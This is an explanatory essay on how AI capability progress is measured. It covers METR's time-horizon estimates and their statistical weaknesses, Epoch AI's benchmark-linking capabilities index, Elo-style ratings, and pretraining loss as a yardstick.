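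Errors in estimated task lengths may have distorted the trend that Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code a little would take, and the researchers suspect that these estimates are too short, particularly for the easier tasks. That would stretch the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

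### Version 1.1 and the estimates since

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to a different software platform, which made little difference to most results.

The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same or nearly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old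 estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
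| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates, and the last two are from after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR gives only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, which was added in May, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

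### Why precision collapses at the top

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. METR has few tasks that the newest models usually fail. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, and METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

With so few tasks, small differences in results have large effects. If a model passes five of ten tasks that each take about 12 hours, its horizon is about 12 hours. If it passes six, its success rate at 12 hours is 60%, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. With a shallow slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, which is roughly what Opus 4.6's results imply, that length is about 24 hours, so one extra success doubles the horizon. In the real calculation, the other tasks also constrain the curve, but only weakly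 near the top of the range.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws the tasks at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon each time. When a draw contains few of the tasks that the model failed, the horizon rises sharply, which is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is so far above the estimate. In a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR wrote of this result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

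A few tasks had a large influence on the estimate for Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a company could have trained on them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) repeated the calculation with only private tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which has five public tasks in the current set. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. METR considers the RE-Bench results legitimate because Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this type of problem, in which the aim is to make a program run faster or score higher. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, had already argued that a model could rise a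 lot on METR's chart by getting a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting.

Even so, the wide interval gives some information. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, but concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. However, the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so the horizon may have more than doubled or hardly changed.

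### How a better model can get a lower horizon

Under this formula, better results can produce a shorter time horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because a single slope has to describe both easy and hard tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure that the curve gave a one-in-a-thousand chance is penalised ten times as much as one it gave an even chance. When a strong model fails a few easy tasks, perhaps through careless mistakes, the fit reduces the penalty by flattening the whole curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

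Suppose a model succeeds on two thirds of four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve passes through that point. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the curve reaches 50% at about 9 hours. If failures on one-minute tasks flatten the slope to 0.4, it reaches 50% at about 13 hours, although the model is no better at long tasks. The 80% horizon falls from 1.8 hours to 1.2. METR saw the same pattern in its experiment, where removing the failures almost doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to over two hours.

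METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One assumes that even the best model fails one easy task in 200, and others drop the logistic shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses the same slope for every model.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to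 go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted unseen results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so it changes the estimates for earlier models more than those for the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows whether this fairly steady rise in difficulty will continue for tasks longer than those METR has now.

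### Whose hours?

A task has no single human completion time, because an expert who knows the code will finish long before a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. On work of this kind, a horizon of four hours for a contractor could be as little as 13 to 48 minutes for a maintainer.

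METR accepts the point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. It adds that its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would take in their own jobs, where they would know the background. The author also acknowledges in the note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

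Another bias lowers the estimated task lengths. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR responds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler also points out that if the stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and growth in recent horizons would look too slow. Outsiders can't check this without more data from METR.

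Random errors in task lengths probably make the highest horizons too high. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that appear longest will therefore be ones whose length METR has overestimated. One statistical correction lowers the highest horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. A cruder check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

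### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

All the tasks in the original study had automatic scoring, and none involved working or competing with other agents. Kwa and colleagues list these features themselves, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites them as evidence that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic.

To measure how much the tidiness of tasks matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether a resource is limited. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This is fairly good evidence that tidiness raises the horizon without changing the trend. However, it covers only the degrees of messiness found in METR's tasks,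 and even the messiest of these had an automatic scorer.

Automatic scoring also links the test to the way developers train models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and a program can score every task METR used. In a note for METR, the author concedes that companies can turn anything with automatic scoring into training material. A test that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard to achieve. METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, which suggests that the overestimate can be large.

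Horizons also vary with the type of work. In other fields, METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at processing images. Horizons grew exponentially there too. The method works badly in some fields. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, though the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The METR author still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian mention similarly weak links between human time and AI success for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If longer tasks aren't harder for AI, the success curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means little.

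*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic formula by itself almost guarantees a steady exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't support this claim, because the fit doesn't use release dates, so the horizons could have followed any path over time. But a weaker version holds. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, the horizon will grow exponentially if the log-odds of success rise by the same amount each year on every task. Even accurate estimates of the horizon would therefore leave open whether hours are the right unit for measuring progress.

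### Success half the time

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that 50% success on 16-hour tasks can transform a research group that checks every result, but is a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, who may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

METR's main reply is that the choice of threshold changes the length of the horizon but hardly changes the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. This is weaker support than it appears, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve. According to the author's note, the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, and better results on very hard tasks can even lower it.

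The customers in that example would want to know the 99% horizon, which METR can't measure. The author's note estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR now has altogether, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If mistakes in the scorer made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the others, but this is an extrapolation. The note also warns against assuming that a model with a horizon twice as long will do twice as much of the work. It may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out.

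### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examines public models' abilities on work that could speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper uses both the time horizon and a statistical model of capability that METR calls MCI. It also has robustness checks, diagnostics for the time horizon, and an appendix on how METR estimates difficulty and uses human timings.

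The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Progress is still exponential on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

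A working week is about 40 hours, a level Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 would take a little over six months, so the two results are reasonably consistent. However, they come from different sets of tasks, and the change of tasks in January moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Both news reports also give a doubling time of about four months for the original chart. The original paper's figure was seven months, and four is close to the rate version 1.1 found for models since 2023.

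The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research where no program can immediately check whether the work is good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. Results like these are hard to put on a time-horizon chart, because when every model fails a task, METR can't tell how fast the models are improving at it.

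Long tasks are hard to add because people have to be timed doing them. METR's professionals typically made about four attempts at each task. Four attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, almost twice as much as all the human work in the original study, and many of the attempts would fail. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an online post calling for longer tasks, predicts that tasks will become exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. People on month-long projects talk to colleagues and get corrections from a manager. None of the tasks behind the earlier charts included such exchanges, so according to a note written for METR, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do the work alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

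Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to find out how long tasks take people. The reply suggests training AI judges to estimate task lengths, or collecting data from people's ordinary work. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from AI models' results, so that a new benchmark wouldn't need its own human study. This would be far cheaper, but it assumes that the relation between human time and AI difficulty stays the same. If a new training method made 40-hour tasks unusually easy for AI, researchers who inferred human times from the new models' results would underestimate how long the tasks take people, and the chart would show only part of the improvement.

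## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale?

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Reusing existing test results is cheaper, but no single benchmark stays useful long enough to provide a long record of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, can't distinguish OpenAI's o1 from o3, because both would get almost everything right. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it can't distinguish them either. Testers also stop running old benchmarks on new models, so the earliest and latest models have few tests in common.

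*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts benchmarks on one scale by linking them through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, that includes its unreleased models.

### How the stitching works

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues begin with a simple picture. A model far too weak for a benchmark scores 0%, one far too strong scores 100%, and in between the score rises in a straight line with capability. Real scores level off gradually at both ends, so the researchers replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve:

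score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α, called the benchmark's discrimination, determines how sharply the score rises as capability passes *D*. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in capability can take a model from answering few of them to answering most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

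Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single question, because only overall scores are available for many benchmarks.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(*C* − *D*)

so the log-odds of a right answer rise in a straight line with capability. Suppose α is 1 and two models take the same benchmark. The first scores 88%, which is log-odds of about 2, so its capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The second scores 27%, which is log-odds of about −1, so it is 1 unit below. The models are therefore 3 units apart. We don't need to know the difficulty to work this out, because it cancels when we subtract.

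Now suppose the stronger model also takes a harder benchmark, again with a slope of 1, and scores 27%. A newer model, which never took the first benchmark, scores 88% on this one. The newer model is 3 units above the model that took both tests, and so 6 units above the weakest, even though those two have no test in common. Giving them both the same test would have revealed little about the gap between them, because by the formula the newest model would score over 99% on the first benchmark and the weakest would score less than 2% on the second.

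Real benchmarks have different slopes, which the researchers also have to estimate from the scores. If two models are 1 unit of log-odds apart on one benchmark and 2 units apart on another, the second benchmark has twice the slope. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

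| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The online post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark's difficulty as the level of capability at which it is most sensitive. The benchmark's slope determines how wide that sensitive range is. ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability is near its difficulty, while WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range.

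### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, each difference *C* − *D* stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero and the unit, as Celsius did with freezing and boiling water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

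Ratios of these scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, but 35% higher than the October 2024 version of that model on the paper's scale. Comparisons between gaps don't depend on the zero or the unit. In the paper, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would still be about halfway if the scale were changed to put GPT-4 at 100 and GPT-5 at 200.

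Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That would make the ECI an interval scale.

### What the scores showed

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had taken every test. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fitted formula explains about 86% of the variation in the scores. On this scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This rate is an average over a slower period before spring 2024 and a faster one after it. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily or at all.

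The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI changed its statistical method the same month (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together, so the uncertainty estimates are better justified.

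That uncertainty is often larger than the differences between competing models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts o3 at 146.8 (range 143.9 to 148.9) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 146.4 (range 143.1 to 148.9). We can't tell from these figures which model is better.

The single number predicts scores on some benchmarks poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicts too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

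Later results support the part about code. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with versions of the index based on a single field. In most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general ECI suggests. They have done worse at mathematics, although the gap is less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

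In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from its results in one field. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. We can't use these domain scores to tell whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

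### One ability or several?

Specialisation would matter less if one underlying ability explained nearly all the differences between models. Researchers test this by using factor analysis and related methods to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. Psychologists used the same approach to argue for general intelligence in people, after finding that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

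AI models show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one dimension explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Individual pairs of tests can still be exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

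*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using tools. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. The first dimension explained 79% of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical test did not support adding a second. Zhu also predicted each professional benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors therefore captured a little information that a single number missed, but this advantage disappeared under a different family of prediction methods.

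The number of abilities researchers find also depends on their statistical rules. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because both increase with age. Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks correlate even if the skills they test have little to do with each other. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true fall could be zero.

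Choosing between one ability and several can greatly affect how similar models rank. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general ability among the open models they studied, along with abilities specific to each benchmark. When they ranked the models by general ability alone, only one of the models in the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

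A single ability scale is much harder to justify when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Its four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

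However, the paper had only 6% of the possible scores, and at first different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on practical tasks. The data show that one ability isn't enough to compare people with AI, but they are too sparse to measure four abilities with much confidence.

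### The curve sets the size of the gaps

On the ECI, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. The conclusion that the second advance was larger depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose largely for its simplicity.

The S-curve measures gaps in log-odds, while a straight line would measure them in percentage points. The two can give different results, as in the example of the three models. The step from 88% to 98% is almost twice as large as the step from 27% to 50% on the S-curve, but less than half as large on a straight line.

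Ho and colleagues also fitted the straight-line version, cut off at 0% and 100%, to their full set of scores. It explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and predicted left-out scores about equally well. So these tests give no reason to prefer one curve to the other.

If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, we could apply any order-preserving transformation to the capabilities, bend each benchmark's curve to match, and get the same predicted scores. The distances between models therefore depend on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Under this assumption, if going from 27% to 50% on one benchmark takes half as much added capability as going from 50% to 88%, the same is true on every other benchmark. Nobody has shown this for AI benchmarks, and there is little reason to expect it,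 since their designers choose questions in very different ways.

The choice of curve probably matters less for the whole index than for a single benchmark. Most models have been tested on several benchmarks and score in the middle on a few of them, where the S-curve is almost straight. Another reasonable curve would mostly move models relative to their neighbours and leave the broad upward trend in place. The risk is greater for claims about acceleration. If newer benchmarks have differently shaped curves from older ones, the error will build up in one direction along the scale and could look like a change in the speed of progress.

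### Benchmarks that follow the models

Because designers fit new benchmarks to the current models, benchmark scores can hide a change in the pace of AI progress. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower ranges of difficulty, scores on each new benchmark could still climb from 20% to 80% within a year. The statistical method would show that these gains are small only if it correctly estimated that the new benchmarks have steep slopes, meaning that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

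A combined scale can link new benchmarks to old ones only through models tested on both. Many of those models score close to 100% on the old benchmark or close to zero on the new one, where small errors matter most. If two models score 96% and 98% on an old test, they are 0.7 units of log-odds apart. But if the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, 98% is really a perfect score, and the test can't determine the distance between the models.

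The method limits the damage by giving little weight to scores near the extremes. Epoch AI also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But giving extreme scores less weight leaves less evidence to connect the old benchmarks to the new. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

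The mix of subjects also distorts the scale. Suppose a new model improves by 10 points at programming and not at all at anything else. Its overall score rises by roughly 5 points if half the benchmarks test programming, and by roughly 8 if four fifths do. A shift towards programming and mathematics benchmarks could therefore make progress appear to speed up just as companies began training reasoning models, which are especially good at those subjects.

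Some of this weighting is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it almost twice the influence, although the questions and answers would be the same. They also think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The general ECI includes little computer security, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a version for that field. No mix is correct, because people don't agree on how much programming should count in general capability compared with, say, understanding images.

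### Chess ratings and school tests

Chess players have a scale whose units mean something definite. If two players have Elo ratings *A* and *B*, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. We can also give each player a strength, so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths. Strength has a true zero (a player who always loses), and doubling it doubles the odds against every opponent, so it is a ratio scale. The assumption is testable too. If Ann beats Ben twice for each loss, and Ben beats Cat three times for each loss, then Ann should beat Cat six times for each loss.

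Some public leaderboards rate AI models in this way, by asking people to choose between two models' answers. The ratings have a clear meaning, but only as a measure of how often one model beats another. A model whose answers are always very slightly better could win nearly every vote and get a far higher rating. Most work also isn't a competition. An engineer needs a bridge design to be sound, and a model that wins 99% of comparisons with a weaker one may still produce unsound designs. Collecting votes also costs more than reusing existing benchmark scores.

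If we treat each test question as an opponent that an AI model beats by answering correctly, the Elo formula becomes the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. The Rasch model gives each question one parameter, its difficulty, and assumes that all questions have the same slope, which means that an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The distance between two AI models therefore doesn't depend on which questions they answered.

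The ECI lacks this property because it lets the slope differ between benchmarks. With the slopes in the table above, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI could restore the property by keeping only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but would have to discard much of its data. Even then, the units would describe success on benchmark questions rather than the ability behind it.

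At the other extreme, some statistical methods assume only that scores rise with ability. These methods can use any such benchmark, whatever the shape of the curve relating score to ability, but they only rank AI systems and don't measure how far apart they are.

The closest parallel to the ECI is the scale that schools use to follow pupils' progress from early childhood to the end of school. Seven-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so testers put some shared questions into the tests for neighbouring ages and link the results into one scale, a technique called vertical scaling. But whether the average pupil's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age can depend on the statistical method, much as the reading gap that Bond and Lang studied depended on the scale.

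School testers have far better data than AI researchers. They can try hundreds of questions on thousands of pupils, whereas Ho and colleagues had 38 benchmarks and 179 models. If school testers can't determine whether children's learning accelerates, researchers probably can't determine whether AI progress does from the ECI alone.

### What supports the index

The growth estimate depends little on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues re-estimated it a hundred times, leaving out a random group of benchmarks each time, and got a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a benchmark other than WinoGrande to set the zero and the unit also made little difference. These checks show that no small group of benchmarks produces the upward trend, but they can't rule out a bias that most benchmarks share, such as a general move towards mathematics and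 programming.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies train specifically for the tests they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks whose results companies publish with ten whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than a quarter of a year's growth and could easily have arisen by chance. This is moderately reassuring, though a comparison of so few benchmarks could miss a real effect.

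The rankings also match what people find when they use the models. GPT-5 ranks above o3, and the hardest FrontierMath problems are rated much more difficult than VPCT, a test of simple visual physics. This agreement supports the order of the models but is weak evidence for the distances between them, because people have only a vague sense of how much better one model is than another.

Better evidence comes from testing whether the index predicts a different measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models with published horizons, and then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but none had more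 than 13 models to compare. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most single tests miss.

This result also suggests that the ECI's units are at least consistent with those of METR's horizon, since a straight line fits the relationship well. But both measures come from logistic curves, so they could share the same distortion. Both also rise with release date, and two quantities that grow over the same years usually correlate strongly even if the relationship between them is slightly curved.

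## Would training loss or computing power be a better yardstick?

Benchmarks, time horizons and combined indices all depend on tasks that somebody chose. AI developers also have two numbers for every model they train that don't require a set of tasks. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Companies used to keep both secret, but in November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss records, and Anthropic also disclosed a rough limit on its compute.

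### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge quantities of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. Testers take a sentence such as "I really like chocolate", show the model the first three words, and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They do the same for the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

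loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The errors are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

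A good predictor can also compress text, because a program can assign short codes to the tokens the model expects. With ideal coding, the size of the compressed file is proportional to the loss, so reducing the loss from 1 to 0.5 halves the file size for the same tokens. As a measure of compression, loss is therefore on a ratio scale, unlike any benchmark score.

Loss has other advantages. Every token in the test text counts, and a slightly better prediction gives a slightly better score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't create a sudden jump. Loss also hasn't saturated, because nobody's next word is fully predictable and models still have room to improve. And it falls in a regular way as developers add compute, a pattern that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, helped to establish in 2020. A simple version is

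loss = *L*₀ + *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *C* is training compute, *a* and *b* are constants, and *L*₀ is the error that no model could remove. If a tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the removable error, then an error of 0.50 above the minimum falls to 0.45, and the next tenfold increase brings it to 0.405. Developers can fit this curve to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before they pay to train it.

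### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

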